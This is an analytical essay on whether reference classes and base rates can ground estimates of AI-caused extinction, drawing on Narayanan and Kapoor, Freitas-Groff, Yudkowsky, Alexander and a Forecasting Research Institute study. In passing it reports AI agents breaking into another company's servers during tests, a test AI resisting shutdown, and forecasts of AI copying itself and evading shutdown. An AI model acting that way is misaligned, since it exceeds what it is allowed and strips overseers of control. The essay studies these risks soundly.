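Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that extinction by AI has no reference class, but they concede that this is "a matter of degree, not kind". Their spectrum starts with coin tosses, where the past is a very reliable guide. For car accidents, the choice of records might change an insurer's estimate by about 20%. Political events are further along. When people asked in 2015 whether Greece would leave the euro, they could compare it with failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor place extinction by AI well beyond these, too far for any numerical estimate to justify a policy.

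Narayanan and Kapoor allow an exception for asteroids, although no asteroid has ever killed all humans. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size, so they can extrapolate to large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture. A weighted average lacks this kind of rule for extrapolating, which physics gives people a reason to trust. Narayanan and Kapoor see no comparable theory for AI, where the uncertainty is about technology and how people govern it.

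Disagreement among forecasters supports the view that past cases can't settle the weights. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave a figure close to zero. Few participants changed their minds after months of trying to persuade one another.

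Narayanan and Kapoor add that a good record on other questions can't show who is right about tiny probabilities. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. If the two answered different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts to tell them apart reliably by Brier score. This overstates the difficulty, because if both answered the same 800 or so questions, all with true probabilities below 1%, the better forecaster would score better about 95% of the time. A more serious problem is that a record on other rare events might not carry over to AI.

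If the lack of a reference class is a matter of degree, it seems more natural to give distant classes less weight and widen the range of estimates than to discard those classes. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that for private use, since they don't object to academic forecasts. They object to governments imposing burdens on people, for example by restricting the release of AI models, based on numbers that no one can justify to those people. One reader replied that such great uncertainty would also undermine Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. That seems right, although they could still say that whoever wants to impose the burdens has to make the case for them.

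### Substitute outcomes

Because the outcome has never happened, Freitas-Groff counts something else that has. Each substitute supplies real data but requires an additional assumption.

| Substitute outcome | What past cases can show | Assumption needed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after humans arrived | How often a dominant newcomer eliminates other species | AI would be to humans roughly what humans were to those species |
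| Share of land or living matter under human control | How much a dominant newcomer takes | The same share measures how much of humanity's future AI would control |
| Deaths in smaller AI incidents | How quickly incidents become rarer as they get larger | The pattern continues up to eight billion deaths |
| Exploding stars that destroy over 30% of the ozone layer | How often such an event happens | It would kill everyone |
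| Recalls of cars and medicines | How often makers miss a serious defect | A missed defect in AI would be catastrophic |

For the exploding stars, the assumption is one factor in a product:

chance of extinction = chance of the substitute × chance of extinction given the substitute

Past cases inform only the first factor. Freitas-Groff in effect sets the second factor to 1, so even some of his figures for known extinction threats include a substitute.

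It is hard to turn the share of species that died out into a probability for humans. If half of all large animal species died out, a randomly chosen one had a 50% chance of dying out. The chance for humans may be lower, because there are eight billion of them, they live on every continent and they can plan a response, which mammoths could not. On the other hand, advanced AI might have a larger advantage over humans than early hunters had over mammoths. Freitas-Groff has no strong view on whether the comparison overstates or understates the danger, but leans slightly towards thinking that it understates it.

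A forecaster estimating shares of resources also has to choose what to measure. Humans use about half of the world's land, but by Freitas-Groff's figures, people and their domesticated animals and plants make up only about 0.016% of its living matter. The first share is about 3,000 times the second, though both are measures of the same species' dominance.

Extrapolating from smaller disasters is even more sensitive. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that an incident with at least 1,000 deaths goes on to kill eight billion people is

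(1,000 / 8,000,000,000)^α

where α measures how quickly large events become rare. If α is 0.5, the chance is about 1 in 2,800. If it is 1, the chance is 1 in 8 million, and if it is 1.5, about 1 in 23 billion. A few dozen small incidents can't determine α precisely, and nothing like the physics of asteroids guarantees that the pattern holds for larger ones.

Despite these assumptions, forecasters can use substitutes to fit weights. The record of animals introduced to islands includes both extinctions and survivals, so a forecaster could use it to test a disputed feature, such as whether people designed the newcomer. Domestic cats would count against the idea that human breeding makes a newcomer safe, because they have helped to wipe out birds on many islands. But cats adapted to living with people, not birds, and they do their owners little harm. Developers also train AI systems to be safe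 for people. Cats are therefore a warning if humans are like the birds and a reassurance if humans are like the owners, and the record of bird extinctions can't settle which comparison is right.

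## Do the chosen features presuppose the conclusion?

When past cases can't settle which comparison is right, a forecaster has to rely on judgment, and a critic may suspect that she has already assumed the answer. A forecaster who fears AI will notice that it resembles the humans who wiped out the mammoths, while one who doesn't will notice that it resembles electricity.

People who call this circular may mean any of four things:

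- Borrowed features. The forecaster took her features from a theory on which AI is dangerous.
- Chosen outcomes. She picked a class because its cases ended the way she expected AI to end.
- Double counting. She used one fact to set the weights and then used it again as evidence.
- Disputed features. She assumed that AI has some feature, such as goals of its own, when that is what people disagree about.

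A forecaster can make any one of these mistakes without making the others.

### How reference class tennis began

Yudkowsky used the term "reference class tennis" in 2010, in *Outside View as Conversation-Halter*. He was partly answering a forum member called taw, who wanted people to dismiss the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself so fast that it soon far exceeds human abilities. Taw grouped this idea with all the other beliefs in a coming new world, good or evil, and said those had a success rate of zero. Hanson had instead used his series of growth jumps to predict much faster growth.

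Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the class of huge changes in how design happens, whose two members were the origin of life and the point at which humans began designing things alongside evolution. That class suggests that anyone who expects the future to look roughly like the past will be far too cautious. He complained that each player could claim afterwards to have been right. If one AI suddenly took over, people would say it had been like the origin of life. If the whole economy sped up, they would say it had been like farming, and if nothing happened, like the prophecies in the Book of Daniel.

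He later described three signs of the game: every player has a different favourite class, the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another, and the player cites the class as if it ended the discussion. He also suspected that people built some of these classes after the fact by collecting cases that ended the way they wanted.

An exchange in the comments on his post shows how easily this happens. One commenter thought the obvious guide to meeting aliens was the record of earlier contacts. Another replied that, in that same record, contacts had become more peaceful as the parties' technology improved, so one could extend the trend and expect very peaceful aliens. The second commenter thought people in such cases search selectively for a class that supports what they already believe, and that calling the result an outside view hides the reasoning behind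 the choice.

Using his homework example, Yudkowsky replied to taw that evidence that the outside view works for homework does not show that we should stop listening to arguments about a new kind of machine. Another problem with the class of failed prophecies is that it contains beliefs instead of dangers. We can use it to judge how much to trust someone who predicts the end of the world. If people make such predictions equally often whether or not there is a danger, a new prediction should not change our estimate of the danger. That is a good reason to ignore a warning, but it doesn't show that AI is safe.

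### Inventions against successor species

The best-known example of the game comes from the blogger Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023). He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI and that we should go ahead with it. Alexander asked readers to imagine a starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. We have no base rate for such an event, but nobody would conclude from this that the ship was harmless.

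He then offered two base rates for AI. People have made about a hundred major inventions since agriculture and none killed humanity, which gives about 0%. But a more intelligent species has succeeded an earlier human or near-human one about a dozen times, wiping it out each time, which gives about 100%. He didn't endorse either figure, and put the chance of extinction at 33%. He argued that a player would need a reason to prefer one base rate to the other.

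Both figures are less informative than they look. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to list it. And since only one human species is left, any list of its ancestors will contain only extinct species, however they disappeared. Some probably evolved into their successors rather than being outcompeted by them, and *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* seem to have shared East Africa for several hundred thousand years.

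More careful counting brings the two classes much closer together. Freitas-Groff's averages for extinction within fifty years are 3.94% for inventions and 6.69% for newly dominant species. Anyone who wants a dramatic contrast has to choose extreme members or extreme ways of counting them, so the problem of chosen outcomes arises within each class as well as between classes.

### Names that carry a theory

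In *Whence Your Abstractions?*, part of the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky told Hanson that using the word "singularity" for brains, farming, industry and AI was "very nearly to finish your thesis right there", because the grouping rests on a causal judgment. One commenter replied that Yudkowsky's favourite term, "optimization process", was just as broad. That seems right. He uses the term for natural selection, human engineers and AI, and anyone who accepts that grouping has gone a long way towards accepting that AI will be as big a change as the arrival of human intelligence.

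Calling AI a technology also involves a causal judgment. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor count AI as normal along with electricity and the internet, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) quotes a passage in which they object to utopian and dystopian visions that treat AI as "akin to a separate species".

Narayanan and Kapoor do have a theory behind their class. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan applies research on how innovations spread. Someone invents a method, companies turn it into products, and people gradually adopt the products and adapt their work to them. He stresses the large gap between a capable model and a useful product. The essay also sets aside superintelligence, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider incoherent as people usually conceive of it. A forecaster who adopts their class therefore assumes that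 the effects of AI will arrive at the speed of adoption and that no AI system will be capable enough to overpower people, which are two of the main points in dispute.

A reviewer in Jotwell, where law professors recommend recent scholarship, thinks the label could become a catchphrase and expects people to misread the word "normal". *AI is not normal technology* (2026) suggests that the essay remains popular mainly because people, including the critic, would like it to be true. People who fear AI often face the opposite accusation, that they enjoy believing they live at the most important time in history, but neither accusation is evidence about AI.

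The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is some evidence against the adoption theory. OpenAI's agents got into another company's servers during OpenAI's own tests, so the harm did not depend on customers adopting anything. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that people contained the attack within days, much as they have contained accidents with other technologies.

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) proposes ways to tell whether AI is continuing the pattern of past technologies or breaking it. One test is whether simple scaling models keep predicting AI performance from the resources that go into a system. This test is weak, because AI could follow a smooth, predictable curve to a level at which people can no longer control it. A more useful test is whether harm grows faster than oversight, because the two sides expect different results.

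Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely on a different comparison in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but it produced people who want things like sweet food and sex, and who now make calorie-free sweeteners and contraceptives. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers who train an AI towards one aim should likewise expect it to end up wanting something else.

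This argument and some of the replies to it predate the book. In 2023 the AI researcher Quintin Pope argued that natural selection shaped only the genes that build a brain, and that training an AI is more like the learning the brain does afterwards. The philosopher William MacAskill objected to the book, arguing that developers, unlike natural selection, can observe an AI in many situations, including ones designed to expose misbehavior, and correct any problems they find.

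If developers have this control, selective breeding might be the better comparison, with the tame sheep and the aggressive bees as cases. But breeders have always been much more intelligent than their animals. A forecaster who uses breeding therefore assumes that developers can judge and correct whatever they create, while one who uses natural selection assumes that developers' foresight won't help much. Both assumptions could be wrong, and neither comes from counting cases.

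### A list of features from the other side

The complaint about borrowed features is historically accurate, since goal pursuit, self-replication, speed and opacity all come from people who worry about AI. That doesn't make the features wrong. A weakened polio virus, for example, can regain its ability to paralyse people no matter who points this out. The more serious risk is that the list omits features that would make AI safe, because people who fear AI have less reason to look for them.

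One way to test how much this matters is to write a list based on the opposite theory. Narayanan and Kapoor have not proposed such a list, but one in the spirit of their work might include whether people design the thing, sell it, and decide where to use it, and whether it spreads only as fast as they adopt it. On their theory, advanced AI has all four features, as do inventions and present AI systems. Newly dominant species have none of them, and neither do alleged extinction threats, if they are all like asteroids.

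The table applies the formula from the earlier worked example to both lists, so each mismatch multiplies a class's similarity by 0.37. One row uses Alexander's rates for inventions and species and keeps Freitas-Groff's for the other two classes.

| Rates for inventions and species | Features from people who fear AI | Features from the "normal technology" view |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's (0% and 100%) | 46% | 0.9% |
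| Freitas-Groff's arithmetic means (3.94% and 6.69%) | 3.2% | 2.0% |

The choice of features determines the estimate with Alexander's rates, but two lists from opposite theories give similar estimates with Freitas-Groff's. The objection about borrowed features is therefore strongest when the classes have very different rates, which is also when people are most tempted to play reference class tennis.

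A list can even give a result that goes against its author's view. With Freitas-Groff's geometric means, the list from the "normal technology" view gives 1.4%, and the list from people who fear AI gives 0.37%. The first list puts nearly half the weight on inventions, whose rate is well above zero only because of Freitas-Groff's prior.

### Counting one fact twice

Double counting is easiest to see in odds. Odds of 1 to 30 mean one chance of catastrophe for every 30 chances of no catastrophe, a probability of 1/31, or 3.2%. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if catastrophe were coming than if it were not.

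Suppose a forecaster starts with odds of 1 to 30. She gives more weight to past cases involving agents that pursued goals, which triples her odds to 1 to 10, or 9%. Then she reads an argument that AI will be dangerous because it will pursue goals, finds it convincing, and triples her odds again to 3 to 10, or 23%. But the argument contained nothing she hadn't already used, so she should have stayed at 9%.

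If G stands for the fact that AI pursues goals, and she has already used G to set her weights, she should update on any further evidence E by

new odds = old odds × P(E given catastrophe and G) / P(E given no catastrophe and G)

If E only repeats G, both probabilities are 1 and the odds stay the same. An argument can also combine old information with new. Suppose it includes a test in which a goal-pursuing AI resisted being shut down, and she thinks this result had a 60% chance if catastrophe is coming and a 40% chance if it is not. The ratio is 1.5, so her odds become 1.5 to 10, a probability of about 13%.

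The error from double-counting grows with the number of features. If four independent features each multiply the odds by 1.5, odds of 1 to 30 become about 1 to 6, a probability of 14%. Counting all four twice gives 46%.

Skeptics can make the same mistake in the other direction. A skeptic who starts at odds of 1 to 10 might give extra weight to inventions because people have kept control of them, which lowers the odds to 1 to 30. If he then cuts the odds to a third again because he is sure people will keep control of AI, he ends up at 1.1% when he should have stopped at 3.2%.

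Double counting is especially easy when someone else set the weights. For example, Freitas-Groff's heavy weight on species already reflects arguments about intelligence. A reader who starts from his average and then raises it because advanced AI will be more intelligent than people counts the same fact twice. To avoid this, she has to know both his weights and his reasons for them.

### What 22 forecasters disagreed about

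After its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute studied why people disagree so much about AI. It recruited 11 people who were skeptical of extinction by AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how the two groups spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting and talking to each other on moderated calls.

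The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. A takeover that left people alive and civilisation running would not count. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Misunderstanding does not explain why the groups stayed so far apart, since each could summarise the other's best arguments well.

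Rosenberg and colleagues did find that the groups started from different base rates. The skeptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group tended to start from the many large animals that died out after a more intelligent species arrived. They observed this in how participants reasoned, but didn't measure how much of the gap it explains. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts during the study, one cited a better understanding of extinctions after humans appeared, and three cited how governments and the public were responding to AI.

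Some concerned participants thought no base rate was much use here. One said that because different classes give different priors, people should doubt very confident starting points. So part of the disagreement was about whether to rely on reference classes at all, which a better choice of weights wouldn't settle.

Another difference looks more like presupposing the answer. A concerned participant noticed that skeptics tended to list everything that would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct, while the concerned group listed everything that would have to go right for it to survive. If each list has four steps and each step has a 50% chance, the skeptics get a 6% chance of extinction and the concerned group gets 94%. The groups differ in which outcome they treat as the default. Both agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether extinction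 or survival was the extraordinary claim.

Rosenberg and colleagues thought much of the gap came from disagreements about AI itself. The groups differed on how soon AI will far exceed people in every relevant domain, how likely it is to develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. These are mostly disputes about features. The skeptics argued that few of the countless goals an AI could have would involve killing people, and one put the chance that an AI would seek human extinction at 15%. The concerned group argued that most goals would be easier to achieve with people out of the way.

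A forecaster can include such a dispute in her estimate. If q is the probability that AI will have the feature, then

p = q × (risk with the feature) + (1 − q) × (risk without it)

Suppose everyone agreed that the risk is 10% if AI develops dangerous goals and 0.1% if it doesn't. Someone who puts q at 15% gets 1.6%, and someone who puts it at 80% gets 8%. These estimates differ by a factor of five, but the medians in the study differed by a factor of more than 160, so disagreement over one feature can't fully explain the gap unless people also disagree about what the feature would do.

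The most useful question the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would report by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median skeptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. One skeptic, called Flint in the study, said such a report would raise their forecast of catastrophe only from 1.1% to 1.3%. For Riley, in the concerned group, the forecast would rise from 30% to 35% with such a report and fall to 24% without one. A report would therefore widen the gap between Flint and Riley from 28.9 to 33.7 percentage points.

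The median pair expected an answer to this question to close only about 5% of their disagreement. Some concerned participants thought a positive finding would reduce the risk, because it would show that the tests work and might prompt governments to act.

People can also disagree about whether a feature has appeared, even after seeing the evidence. One question in the study was whether developers would try to disable one of their own expensive AI systems after it showed "power-seeking behavior", which included hacking on its own initiative. OpenAI's response to the July attack, when it locked away the weights of the model mainly responsible, comes close to this. But a skeptic could say that the agents were in the middle of a hacking test and were only trying to pass it. Rosenberg and colleagues anticipated this problem, suggesting that someone who thinks dangerous AI is unlikely will expect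 most positive answers to be true only in a technical sense.

### Four possible remedies

Forecasters could do several things to answer the charge of circularity. The table shows how far each one would help.

| Remedy | Borrowed features | Chosen outcomes | Double counting | Disputed features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the features before looking at outcomes | No | Partly | No | No |
| Let opponents nominate features | Mostly | Partly | No | No |
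| Require features to predict outcomes outside AI | Mostly | Mostly | No | No |
| Publish results under several sets of features | Shows the effect | Shows the effect | No | Shows the effect |

Fixing the features in advance works well when the outcomes don't exist yet. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right* (Bowes, 2025) reports two studies, with 6,181 Americans in total, that tested three rival hypotheses about whether people's politics affect how readily they change their beliefs in response to evidence. The researchers registered the studies in advance, so nobody could adjust a hypothesis to fit the answers.

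A forecaster working on AI can't do quite the same, because everyone already knows that the mammoths died and that no invention has killed everyone. She can still use unfamiliar cases, such as little-known introductions of species to islands. She can also have one person list the features and another score the cases without knowing how they ended. Otherwise, a scorer who knows that an island lost its birds can easily decide that the birds had no experience of predators.

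Letting opponents nominate features comes from adversarial collaboration, in which opposing scientists jointly design decisive tests (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*). It is the best protection against omissions, since skeptics would surely add a feature like "designed by people".

The Forecasting Research Institute's study suggests that agreeing on a list of features may be difficult. Its organisers and participants proposed about 250 questions that might change people's minds, but the two groups' favourites had little in common. The concerned group mostly favoured questions about research on making AI safe, while the skeptics favoured questions about lethal technologies and demonstrations of harmful behaviour. A list that satisfied everyone would be far too long for the small number of past cases, so each side might have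 to accept a limit of two or three features.

Opponents may also nominate the same feature for opposite reasons. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how the forecast of catastrophe by 2100 would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten of the 22 participants said the risk would be higher, eight said lower and four said it would not change. Some thought such growth would show that people can control powerful AI, and others thought it would bring dangerous AI closer. A forecaster can't say whether this feature raises or lowers the risk, so it fails the earlier test for causal features.

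Requiring each feature to predict outcomes outside AI is the most demanding remedy, and the only one that can show a feature is wrong regardless of who proposed it or why. Opacity, for instance, predicted outcomes poorly among drugs, and goal pursuit seemed to matter mainly in powerful things that nobody could restrain. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study proposed similarly checking whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments on every subject or only about AI. Trusting them on every subject would be a method, whether good or bad, but trusting them only about AI may be special pleading.

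The remedy fails for features that no past case had. Another reader pointed out that no highly deadly technology has ever been cheap and easy to copy, that supply chains have never run entirely without people, and that no hacker has ever been able to take over all of our technology at once. The reader offered this to explain why skeptics can simply point to the record. But advanced AI might create these missing conditions, and nobody can use the record to test what would happen then.

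Publishing results for several feature lists at least lets readers see how much the choice of features matters. In the earlier worked example, different lists gave estimates from 1.8% to 4.7%. With Alexander's rates, the lists in this section give 0.9% to 46%, so publishing only the 46% would hide how heavily it depends on the chosen list.

*Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown's CSET, makes a related case for giving more than one number. It argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, and that a single probability is not always the best way to express ignorance. Suppose you know that one side of a die has a star, and that three other sides might have one. You could reasonably say 1/6 if asked how confident you are that a star will come up, and 4/6 if asked whether one could. Similarly, a forecaster could report the lowest and highest results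 from her feature sets. However, anyone could widen that range by adding an absurd feature set, so it means little unless both sides have agreed on which sets to include.

None of these remedies prevents double counting. To avoid it, the forecaster can write down every fact she used to choose and weight her classes, and cross them out when they come up again in an argument. Yudkowsky suggested in the comments on his 2010 post that people should list the events they are using as evidence, without their labels, and then ask how much the events alone imply about the future. Such a list would also make repeated facts easier to spot.

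Disputed features are the hardest problem. Publishing results with and without a feature shows how much the forecast depends on it, but someone still has to decide whether AI has it. The two sides could agree on a definition and on judges they both trust, but such judges may be hard to find. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked what would happen if several leading safety researchers became much less worried, the concerned group said this would change their minds a great deal, while the median skeptic said it would make no difference. Even trusted judges could assess only existing systems, and the forecast depends on the features of later ones.
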